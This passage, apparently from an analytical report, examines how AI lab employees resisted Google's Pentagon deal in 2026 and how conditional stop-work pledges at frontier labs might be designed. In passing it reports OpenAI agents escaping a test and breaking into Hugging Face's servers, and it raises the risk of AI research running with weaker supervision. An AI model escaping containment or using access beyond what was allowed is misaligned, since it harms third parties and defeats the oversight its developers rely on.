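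Laura Nolan, the engineer who left Google over Maven, blamed layoffs, and added that companies hoped AI might replace engineers. The DeepMind researcher also thought that automation had made internal pressure harder to mount. This is plausible for ordinary programmers, but the best AI researchers could easily leave. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Meta and Microsoft were recruiting DeepMind staff with large cash offers, while OpenAI and Anthropic offered shares that might rise sharply in value when the companies went public. Five current and former employees attributed recent departures to these offers, low morale and frustration with Google's position in the AI race, and did not mention the Pentagon. The staff Google would have found hardest to replace had plenty of bargaining power, but few seem to have used it against the deal.

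Employees also had more to fear from protesting. In April 2024 staff held sit-ins at two American offices over Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. Google fired about 28 people that week, according to HR NEWS, and the protesters' group puts the eventual total at about 50. The company said those it fired had disrupted workplaces and made colleagues feel unsafe. Some of the fired workers said many of those dismissed had not entered the offices, and the workers complained to the federal labour board. In Britain, an engineer has brought a legal claim over his treatment after protesting against sales to Israel, though a DeepMind spokesperson said his account did "not accurately reflect the facts" (Computer Weekly's *Google AI engineer claims dismissal for opposing tech sales to Israel*). Google did not dismiss anyone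 in 2024 merely for signing a letter, as far as these accounts show, but about a third of those who wrote to Pichai withheld their names.

Google had also made it harder for staff to find each other. Laura Nolan said that after Maven the company closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, where most employees had first learned about the project. Turner worked around this by posting arguments against the deal in DeepMind's discussion channel, noting who responded with a heart, and privately inviting those people to sign the letter to Dean. One message drew more than 125 hearts. This method worked well for a few hundred colleagues, but he could hardly have reached the whole company with it.

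Finally, the executives had changed their minds. In 2018 Google had no settled policy on military AI, and several of its leaders had doubts. By 2026 it had sought defence work for years, removed the weapons exclusion and publicly explained why. A petition is most likely to succeed when managers are undecided, and these managers had decided before most of the signatories knew about the contract.

In March 2026 the New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven after the 2018 protest. They also worried that it might withdraw again, since several of its researchers, including Dean, had signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic. But the Pentagon signed with Google the following month.

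### Turner's attempt to persuade Jeff Dean

Turner had a different theory of how employees could influence Google. In January, after federal agents killed two people during immigration operations, he began trying to stop Google from selling cloud services to the agencies involved. He decided that the company would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, and that ten people who were very hard to replace would matter more. He then narrowed the ten to one, Dean, who was Google's 30th employee. Staff revered him. Dean had also signed the 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, and in February he had said publicly that he still supported it.

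Turner saw an advantage in relying on one person. If several senior people threatened to leave together, Pichai could offer some of them large retention bonuses, and the rest would no longer know whom to trust. Turner found a few senior employees who signalled that they would back Dean if he confronted Pichai, but the plan did not depend on them.

In early March, Dean signed the brief supporting Anthropic at Turner's request, which made him the only Google executive to break publicly with the company's silence. When the two met for lunch on 17 March, Turner brought a 25-page proposal on military contracts that he had written in his own time. It would have required human control over each use of force and ruled out AI profiling of people who were not already under investigation. A seven-person body appointed by the chief scientist would have reviewed contracts, and Google would have had to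 tell its AI staff each year if it had overruled the body's advice. Turner proposed that Dean head the body, but Dean did not take up the idea.

Turner then sent the proposal to Hassabis, who asked two senior policy staff to evaluate it. They passed Turner to more junior colleagues and, he says, never gave him an assessment. Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms. He wanted Google to offer them and walk away if it had to.

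This is one participant's account, and Turner warns that readers cannot check his descriptions of private conversations, which he kept brief and did not quote. His main inference about Dean is also uncertain. Turner guesses that Dean never threatened to resign, because he thinks a real threat would have won at least some binding limits. But Dean may have made a threat that Pichai rejected, or argued against the deal in ways Turner could not see. Pichai may also have feared the government more than losing his chief scientist.

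Turner also criticises people outside Google. At a conference in Paris on 25 February, Stuart Russell, who had proposed the first open letter on autonomous weapons, told members of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI that they would probably vote on a statement supporting Anthropic. The association never held the vote. By Turner's account, its interim director, Mark Nitzberg, said that it needed more time to draft a statement, that it was unsure which principle to cite, and later that Anthropic's own statement had made one unnecessary. Needing more time is a fair reason when a deadline is two days away, but Google did not sign for another two months.

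On 5 August Google announced that Dean was leaving with three colleagues to found Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate scientific experiments. Hassabis would give up running DeepMind and become its chairman. Pichai had tried over several meetings to keep Dean and his colleagues, which supports Turner's belief that Dean had leverage. The founders said they wanted the fun and freedom of a start-up. *The messy politics behind Google's big AI shakeup* (Field, 2026) quotes two outside observers who suspected that the Pentagon deal had contributed to the departures. But neither claimed to know, and Google is investing in the new company (Axios, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, 2026), so it would be a mistake to count the departures as resignations in protest.

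### Whether the deal breaks the 2018 pledge

DeepMind signed the pledge as an organisation, and Hassabis, Dean and DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg signed as individuals. They promised not to participate in or support the development or use of weapons that select and attack people without human intervention. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, a shorter version of his essay, Turner writes that the deal and the 2025 change of principles "appear to violate" the promise. The change of principles is the weaker example, because a company can delete a rule against weapons without helping anyone build them.

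The deal is harder to judge against the pledge. If officers use Gemini to summarise intelligence, or to suggest targets that a person approves one by one, nobody has broken the pledge. No public evidence shows that the Pentagon has used Gemini in a weapon that chooses its own targets. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Fortune thought such models were still too slow and too large to run on a drone. Both parties to the deal also agreed that the system should not be used for autonomous weapons without appropriate human control.

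But that agreement is not enforceable, and Google has given up its means of checking whether the Pentagon respects it. Unlike a researcher whose free code ends up in a weapon without her knowledge, Google knows its customer, knows that the customer wants autonomous weapons, and accepted terms that give it no veto. As Turner puts it, "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility", and he is right that a company cannot keep a promise by arranging not to hear about breaches. If Google's engineers adjusted a filter so that Gemini could select targets without human approval, they would be supporting an autonomous weapon under any interpretation.

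The deal allows the Pentagon to do what DeepMind promised not to support, and DeepMind might never know if it did, but this is not a proven breach of the pledge. The lab's best excuse is that Google owns it and could sign without its consent, but that doesn't settle what the individual signatories should have done. Turner thinks they had to leave once Google signed, since they would otherwise keep improving a model that the military could use in these weapons. This strict reading of "support" would equally oblige any signatory who works on the main models at OpenAI or Microsoft to resign. A less demanding reading would let Hassabis stay until he had good reason to think that the Pentagon was using Gemini in this way, though under the contract he may never get one.

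Turner's more modest demand is easier to accept. He says signatories who stay should explain how their work is consistent with the pledge, or admit that they no longer stand by it and say why. Hassabis does neither when he defends working with governments in general, because he could favour military contracts and still insist on a binding exclusion for the weapons the pledge covers.

### Resignations, a union and a strike that did not happen

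Turner left on 9 June without another job. When he published his essay in July, he knew of only one other person who had resigned over the deal, René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Google's Android software. Mayrhofer wrote to colleagues that the American government had repeatedly used "any lawful purpose" to cover violations of international law. By August several employees had publicly given the deal as their reason for leaving, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher, resigned in early October because he thought Google's oversight of military uses was inadequate. He also said that staff were afraid to speak because their contracts barred public criticism of the company. According to Paul's *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts*, Google replied that employees had safe channels for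 raising concerns and that its policies prohibited retaliation.

In May, DeepMind's British staff began a campaign for what would be the first union at a frontier lab, according to *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026). They wanted Google to restore its promise on weapons and surveillance, create an independent ethics body, and give each employee the right to refuse projects on moral grounds. An engineer with that right could pledge to refuse work without risking her job. The right would help less with a general-purpose model, because someone who improves Gemini's reasoning improves it for every customer and has no separate military project to refuse.

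Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, used AI to help electricity grids route power, and nobody had asked her to work on a weapon. She joined DeepMind in 2023, organised colleagues for more than a year, and left on 20 October 2026, according to Virgilio's *Italiana Sofia Liguori lascia Google Deepmind per l'uso dell'AI in campo militare*. Besides the Pentagon deal, she objected to Google's work for Israel, which she believed made the company complicit in genocide. Israel rejects that charge, and Google denies that its technology is being used to harm civilians.

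By the time she left, Liguori no longer believed that petitions alone were enough. "We should have gone on strike this year," she told The Intercept. The day after news of the deal, she stopped work herself, using sick leave and holiday for what she called a personal sick-out.

Liguori's suggestion deserves more credit than Turner gave strikes in January, when he judged them ineffective because he thought Google depended on a few stars. If the 1,000 people who eventually signed the April letter were split between departments like the first 560, about 400 worked on AI and another 400 in cloud computing. Even if none of them was a star, a stoppage by that many people would have hurt Google, whose Gemini 3.5 Pro model was already months late by August.

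A strike would also have been much harder to organise than a letter. Signing a letter did not commit anyone to losing pay, and a third of the original signatories withheld their names. DeepMind's London staff had no recognised union when Google signed. US law protects workers who act together for "mutual aid or protection", with or without a union, but HR NEWS sees obstacles to applying it to protests over how customers use a company's products. Organisers would have had to choose a demand that enough colleagues would support. Liguori found broad agreement at DeepMind on the two limits Anthropic had defended, but many of her colleagues accepted that the West needed military AI to defend against Russia and China. A strike for those two limits would probably have drawn more people than one against all classified work.

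## Conditional pledges at AI labs

A strike of the kind Liguori wanted can fail because each employee waits for others to go first. An assurance contract avoids this problem because nobody has to stop work until enough colleagues have promised to stop too. Staff at frontier labs signed many documents in 2026, but nobody has reported a pledge at any of these labs that takes effect once a set number of people sign.

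### What lab staff have signed

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures that day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The signatories warn that once AI systems automate AI research, progress could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They say competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody yet has the means to slow everyone together. Their only request is that the US government support international work on technical methods and rules that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

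The signatories asked for the means to slow AI later, not for a slowdown now. Some news outlets missed this difference, including ABC7 Los Angeles in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thinks the narrow request was clever because people could sign it without agreeing on whether a slowdown was needed yet. Like the letters about Pentagon contracts earlier that year, the letter did not commit its signatories to refuse anything. Anthropic called it a "petition" when endorsing it, which is accurate in the sense used here.

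Many senior people signed, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anca Dragan, who had signed the 2018 weapons pledge as a university researcher, signed this one as Google's head of AI safety. Tyler Johnston, founder of the campaign group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that it was "striking" to see so many staff from different companies agree.

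The signatories were still a small minority of the labs' employees. Mowshowitz reproduces a count by Andrew Trask, who found that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff (546 of 5,567), 3.3% of OpenAI's (350 of 10,473) and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's (199 of 10,219) had signed. Trask's staff totals come from LinkedIn and presumably include lawyers and salespeople, so the share of researchers who signed is probably higher. Elon Musk's xAI was conspicuously missing.

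OpenAI also endorsed the statement. It said the world might at some point need to pace AI development, and that it hoped to contribute to American-led work on the tools. Endorsing the statement required little of the companies, because the signatories had asked the government to act. Staff and management were lobbying Washington together, unlike in 2023, when OpenAI's staff threatened their own board.

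The labs went further in September, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly resigned on the 8th and accused his employer and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". According to The Irish Times, staff at several labs then urged their executives to pause development until they had proper safeguards. Four days later Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Amodei also wanted the American government to help the labs agree on limits, which is close to what the July signatories had asked for, but President Trump resisted a slowdown.

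It is hard to say how much the July statement contributed to any of this. Earlier that month, OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and staff at three labs had met to discuss what to do. That incident and Coxon's resignation explain the September promises at least as well as the statement does. A month later, OpenAI was still finalising contracts with its outside assessors.

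On 10 September Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. It aims to create "stronger safeguards" and to help workers jointly "hold a company to its safety commitments". Mishkin suggested that people who stayed at the labs ask themselves "how to use your leverage in staying". The coalition helps employees organise, which might one day lead to a pledge, but joining does not commit them to refusing work.

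Other plans for stoppages in 2026 also lacked such a trigger. DeepMind's staff in London considered "research strikes" during their union campaign. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partner organisations for a walkout on 20 October, but that was a protest for the general public. A secret pledge may exist at some lab, since the best-known design keeps names hidden until enough people have signed.

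### A promise to stop for K months

That design comes from *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a May 2026 post on LessWrong, a web forum where people discuss AI risk. Its author suspects that many researchers keep doing work that worries them because they feel powerless to change anything alone. Seeing them stay, the public may conclude that the risks can't be very serious. The design is modelled on a recent moratorium in synthetic biology, in which scientists agreed to halt work towards "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's normal molecules.

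The organisers would first survey lab employees, asking whether they would sign any version of a conditional pledge and, if not, what was stopping them. Honest answers could endanger employees' jobs, so the author thinks an ethics board would have to approve the survey. In practice, a university or research institute would need to run it.

If enough people seemed willing, the organisers would collect signatures. Each signatory would agree to "walk away from my work on AI model advancement" for at least K months once at least N employees at every frontier lab had signed. Signatories could take a holiday, a sabbatical or unpaid leave, walk out against company policy, or come to work and do only safety research.

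The author leaves both numbers open. N is hard to choose because the lab with the least interested staff can stop the pledge from taking effect. The author's provisional list has seven labs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. If each had an independent 80% chance of reaching N, all seven would reach it only about 21% of the time. Success at one lab would probably encourage staff at the next, which would improve the odds. But xAI's absence from the July statement suggests that its chance is far below 80%.

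If a pledge takes effect only when N researchers at each of seven labs have signed, a small lab needs a larger share of its researchers to sign than a large one does. Organisers could instead require a percentage of each lab's researchers, or let the pledge take effect once five of the seven labs reach the threshold. Either change would make the pledge easier to trigger, but under the second, two labs could carry on while the others stopped.

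Choosing K, the length of the stoppage, involves a similar trade-off. A longer stoppage gives governments and safety researchers more time, but it is harder on the signatories and lets outsiders catch up. Two or three months is very little time to pass a law, so a short stoppage would have to work mainly by alarming legislators, who would see several hundred well-paid experts give up income over a danger they themselves had described.

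The author argues that the pledge would be useful even if it failed. A growing number of signatures would show that researchers were willing to make sacrifices, and a pledge that never gathered enough signatures to take effect would undermine the claim that the industry can regulate itself. The second argument is weak, because a lab's lobbyist could cite the short list of signatures as evidence that the people who know AI best are not very worried. Organisers would do well to run the survey first and drop the plan if the answers were discouraging.

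### Secret names and public totals

Signatories would give their real names and prove where they worked. The organisers would keep the names confidential until every lab had reached N, and would meanwhile publish a running total for each lab under a label such as "Org. A". Signatories could use the totals to see when a stoppage was getting close, so that they could save money and make plans. But managers could also read the totals, and insiders could often guess which lab was which. Managers who saw their own lab's total approaching N could offer bonuses to anyone who stayed.

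The hardest practical problem is verifying that a signatory works at a lab without letting the lab know that she has signed. The organisers could email her work address, but her employer controls that account, and the author concludes that every way of authenticating it carries some risk. She could show a payslip instead, but the organisers would then hold evidence that a hacker might steal or a court might demand.

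Lax verification is also risky, because managers could ask loyal employees to sign. The pledge could then reach its trigger only with signatures from people who did not intend to stop work. When the stoppage began, the sincere signatories would be exposed and outnumbered.

Encryption could help prevent leaks. Some systems for reporting sexual assault keep each report encrypted until several people have named the same attacker. Organisers could similarly encrypt the list of signatories so that nobody, including themselves, could read it before enough people had signed. But encryption can't prove that a signatory works at OpenAI.

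The author would also let people withdraw if their circumstances changed, and expect them to withdraw if they left the lab. This is fair to signatories, but people who signed believing nothing would happen might rush to withdraw as the total neared N. The organisers would need to announce a cutoff for withdrawals in advance.

### Where to set the trigger

Suppose a lab with 1,000 researchers can keep its main projects going unless 200 of them stop work. If every signatory would keep her word, the organisers could have the pledge take effect at 200 signatures. If 30% would renege, they would need 200 ÷ 0.7, or about 286.

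An engineer deciding whether to sign this contract can consider how many of her colleagues will sign. If fewer than 285 do, her signature has no effect and she loses nothing by signing. If exactly 285 do, her signature starts the stoppage. If 286 or more do, the stoppage happens without her, and she gets whatever safety it brings while keeping her salary.

The lab will also try to replace the people who leave. If it hires 50 engineers from rival companies, 250 of its own researchers have to stop work to leave it 200 short. In general, the trigger is the sum of the number of people who must be missing and the number the lab can replace, divided by the share of signatories who keep their word.

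| Share who renege | Nobody replaced | 50 replaced | 100 replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 223 | 278 | 334 |
| 30% | 286 | 358 | 429 |
| 38% | 323 | 404 | 484 |
| 50% | 400 | 500 | 600 |

The 38% row is based on the Elsevier boycott, in which 38% of the signatories who had published anything broke their promise. Stopping work at a lab is a very different sacrifice from choosing a journal, so the rate among lab researchers could be much higher or lower. If 80% would break the pledge, all 1,000 researchers would have to sign it even if the lab replaced nobody.

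A pledge that covers several labs should make it harder for a lab to replace staff who stop work, because some of the best people at rival labs will have promised to stop too. But signers promise only to stop advancing AI models, and colleagues who did not sign can still change employers.

Even if the 30% estimate is correct, a trigger of 286 gives little better than an even chance that at least 200 people will stop. Organisers who wanted to be 95% sure would need about 305 if signatories decided independently, but they won't. If a manager offers everyone a large bonus, or the building looks full on the first morning, a hundred people may change their minds together, which 19 extra signatures wouldn't offset.

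One remedy would be to ask signers to commit twice. Once 286 people had signed, they would have two days to confirm, and nobody would stop work unless at least 200 confirmed. This would filter out people who had signed lightly, but it would also give the lab two days to persuade the others to back out.

The signatories' jobs also matter. Safety researchers may be the most willing to sign, but they have no capabilities work to withhold. If a third of the 286 signatories worked only on safety, and 30% of the rest reneged, about 133 people would stop doing work the lab needed. To make up for the safety researchers, the organisers would have to raise the trigger to 429 signatures or count only those from people who build and train models.

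### Paying people to sign

The economist Alexander Tabarrok devised a variant, the dominant assurance contract, that pays people who sign if too few others do. Suppose ten people would each gain $100 from a project that costs $800. An organiser asks each of them for $80, promises to go ahead only if all ten pay, and otherwise returns their money plus $5. Someone who expects the others to refuse should sign, because she will make $5. If she expects them all to sign, she should still sign, because her $80 secures a benefit worth $100.

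Under one conditional pledge suggested for AI labs, engineers would have promised to quit together if 90% of the engineers at each major lab signed by the end of 2024. If too few signed by then, each signer would have received $500.

Tabarrok's reasoning doesn't apply well to AI labs. In his example the project needs all ten people, so nobody can leave it to the others. In a lab of 1,000 where 286 signatures are enough, hundreds of people can leave it to the others. His contributors also hand over their money at the start, whereas an engineer who signs a pledge still has to stop work later. She could sign in the hope of collecting $500 if the pledge missed its trigger, and keep working if it didn't, so the payment might attract the people most likely to renege.

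The sum is also far too small for anyone who means to keep the promise. An engineer who would lose $500,000 in a stoppage, and thinks there is a 10% chance of one, has an expected loss of $50,000. She would be paid only in the other 90% of cases, so the payment would have to be about $55,600 to cover that loss, ignoring any value she puts on slowing AI down. Paying that to 285 people, one short of the trigger, would cost almost $16 million at a single lab. A donor with that much money might do better to support people during a stoppage.

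### Shares and visas

Much of a lab researcher's wealth is in shares that she receives gradually, and if she leaves, she forfeits those she hasn't yet received. A stoppage could also lower the value of the shares she already owns, and in September OpenAI and Anthropic were both planning to sell shares to the public within a year.

A temporary stoppage is cheaper for her than resigning. Suppose she is due $4 million of shares in equal amounts over four years and has worked for one. If she resigns, she gives up $3 million. If she takes three months of unpaid leave and the company pauses her schedule, she delays $250,000. The LessWrong proposal therefore has an advantage over a threat to quit, unless the company dismisses her.

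Dismissal is worse for people on work visas. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* cites an estimate that about two-thirds of the top AI researchers in the United States were educated abroad. Many have since become citizens or permanent residents, but a researcher on an H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers, has 60 days to find a new sponsor after losing her job. Under American immigration rules, a visa holder doesn't lose her status merely by taking part in a strike, so the danger comes from being dismissed or replaced.

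Supporters have proposed that non-profits prepare to sponsor visas for researchers who lose their jobs. Most of these researchers have already been through the annual visa lottery and could usually move to a new employer without entering it again. But the new job has to be genuine, and few non-profits could suddenly find real work and salaries for dozens of people. The organisers could more easily tell visa holders not to sign, but they would then lose a large share of the people the labs most need.

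### Dismissal and the loss of cautious staff

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Korbak said he had been told he was fired for how he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Balesni believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

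OpenAI denied this. Its research leaders wrote that they never dismiss anyone for raising concerns (statement reproduced in Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). They also said the investigation had found a further breach of trust, which they did not describe. Wiblin thinks the reasons first given to the three were weak and probably a pretext, and cites later Wall Street Journal reporting that traced the firings to a leak investigation (*Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*). The researchers denied being the source of the leak (Engadget, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*).

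Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and neither side has said that a pledge to stop work was involved. Wang warned those still at OpenAI that "you could be next, without being told why", and the uncertainty alone could discourage people from signing a pledge.

The design partly protects signatories from dismissal, because the lab learns their names only once there are hundreds of them. Dismissing 286 researchers would hurt a lab far more than dismissing three. The organisers don't have that protection, because they have to approach colleagues one by one, months before many have signed, and any of those colleagues could tell a manager.

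A stoppage could also leave a lab with less cautious staff. The employees who worry most about AI are the most likely to sign and to keep their word. If the lab permanently replaced them, their successors would probably worry less and be less inclined to oppose its next dangerous decision. A pledge to return after K months is safer in this respect than a mass resignation, provided the lab lets people return. Signatories who came to work but did only safety research would avoid the problem almost entirely, if their managers tolerated it.

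### Labs that do not join

An engineer at Anthropic may think it irresponsible to stop work while OpenAI carries on, and an engineer at OpenAI may think the same about Meta. Requiring N signatures at every lab addresses both concerns, because neither engineer has to stop unless staff at the lab they are worried about do too. It does not address concerns about labs that aren't on the list.

A commenter on the LessWrong proposal estimated how quickly outsiders could catch up, using an index that combines many AI tests into one score. In May 2026 OpenAI's best model scored 160, Meta's 155 and xAI's 154, while the top score was rising by 13.6 points a year. At that rate, a five-point gap equals a little over four months of progress. The commenter judged that labs he did not trust were two to five months behind, and that a year-long stoppage would therefore need people at xAI to join. The proposal's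 author agreed that the second-tier labs were close behind, and pointed out that the pledge already covered Meta and xAI.

If the pledge includes Chinese labs such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, it will probably never take effect, because their staff would face government scrutiny as well as the loss of their jobs. If it leaves them out, some Western researchers may refuse to sign. Those researchers might accept a two-month stoppage, since it would use up only part of the American lead.

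Amodei makes a related argument about governments, writing that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up "relatively little strategic advantage". He may be right about a limit that applies to everyone, but he was not describing a stoppage at a few labs. If AI has begun to speed up its own development, two months could be worth more to a competitor than they would have been in 2024.

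### What the law protects

Advocates of organising at the labs argue that researchers don't need a formal union to have legal protection, which is largely true in the United States under the National Labor Relations Act of 1935. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court sided with seven non-union workers fired for walking out of a bitterly cold machine shop. But the Act excludes supervisors, which could rule out research leads with real authority over other staff.

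The advocates also argue that many safety demands are workplace demands, but the law gives this argument less support. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court accepted that employees may campaign on wider issues that affect them as employees, but added that some causes are too remote from their jobs to be protected. In 2004, the National Labor Relations Board refused to protect nursing-home workers who had reported excessive heat to a state hotline, because they had acted for the residents rather than themselves. Researchers who stopped work because AI might harm the public would face the same difficulty.

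Employees would have a stronger legal case if they demanded protection for whistleblowers, or guarantees about the automation of their own jobs. But a lab might meet a demand chosen for its legal strength and still go on automating AI research, for example by promising generous severance to everyone whose job it automated.

Under *NLRB v. Mackay Radio* (1938), an employer can't fire people for striking over pay or conditions, but it can hire permanent replacements and make the strikers wait for a vacancy. Workers who strike against their employer's violations of labour law are generally entitled to their jobs back. The News International's *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (2026) reports that roughly 14,000 security guards at the Californian offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and other technology companies authorised such a strike in September 2026. The guards work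 for staffing agencies, and researchers with a grievance about AI safety could not simply copy them.

The mildest form of the LessWrong pledge may carry the most legal risk. American labour law generally doesn't protect employees who stay at work and draw their pay while refusing some duties, so a researcher who did only safety projects without permission could be easier to dismiss than one who walked out. In Britain, where many of DeepMind's staff work, protection from dismissal generally requires a union ballot, and the dispute must concern employment matters.

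The Irish Times reports that AI companies feared legal trouble if they agreed among themselves to pause, because antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce. Altman has said, however, that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. Advocates of organising argue that employees have more freedom than executives to make such agreements.

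They are partly right. Congress exempted much collective action by workers from antitrust law in the Clayton Act of 1914 and later laws. In *United States v. Hutcheson* (1941), the Supreme Court held that unions keep this exemption as long as they act in their own interest and do not combine with non-labour groups. Four years later, in *Allen Bradley v. Local Union No. 3*, an electricians' union lost the exemption because it had joined manufacturers and contractors in a scheme to keep outside goods out of New York.

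Staff at several labs who wrote their own pledge would therefore be in a stronger legal position than Altman and Amodei would be if they agreed a pause between themselves. The staff would lose much of that advantage if executives also signed the pledge, as they did the July statement, or encouraged it as a way round the law. The exemption may also not cover a stoppage meant to slow down a technology, because the cases behind it mostly concern jobs and pay.

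Legal protection matters most to the first dozen organisers, whom a lab could do without. A group of several hundred researchers needs it less, because no lab would dare to sack that many people whom its rivals would love to hire. Wiblin thinks labs respond to criticism partly because they are afraid of losing staff. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, drew on internal messages to report one case of employees getting their way.

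### When AI does more of the research

A walkout slows a lab only if the lab needs the people who walk out. A commenter on the LessWrong proposal suggested that progress might depend mainly on computing power and data, in which case even a well-supported walkout would achieve little. The author replied that labs were generally thought to still need their researchers, but conceded that the period in which researchers could have a major impact might be ending.

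Anthropic's figures suggest that the window in which researchers could slow AI development by refusing to work is closing quickly. *When AI builds itself*, which the company published in June 2026, reported that Claude models had written more than 80% of the code it merged in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In September, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the second estimate, and people still supervised the work.

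These percentages do not measure how many researchers a lab could do without. Even if Claude writes four-fifths of the code, Anthropic may still need more than a fifth of its engineers, because they may now spend their time choosing experiments and checking results. For a while automation could even strengthen the engineers' position, since losing one who directs the work that ten used to do would stop as much research as losing all ten did before.

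That advantage lasts only as long as the lab can't hand her remaining tasks to a machine or another engineer. In the example of the 1,000 researchers, AI systems that could cover for 100 absent people would raise the trigger from 286 to 429, as would 100 recruits from rival labs. If the systems could cover for 500, all 1,000 researchers would have to sign. If a pledge takes two years to organise, its original trigger might therefore be too low by the time enough people have signed to reach it.

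Automation also makes it harder to stop work safely. If the people who supervise AI research walk out, their managers can halt the research or let the systems run with less supervision. A lab racing its competitors might choose the second, which the signatories would struggle to defend after the Hugging Face attack. They would have to exempt the staff who monitor and secure the models from the stoppage.
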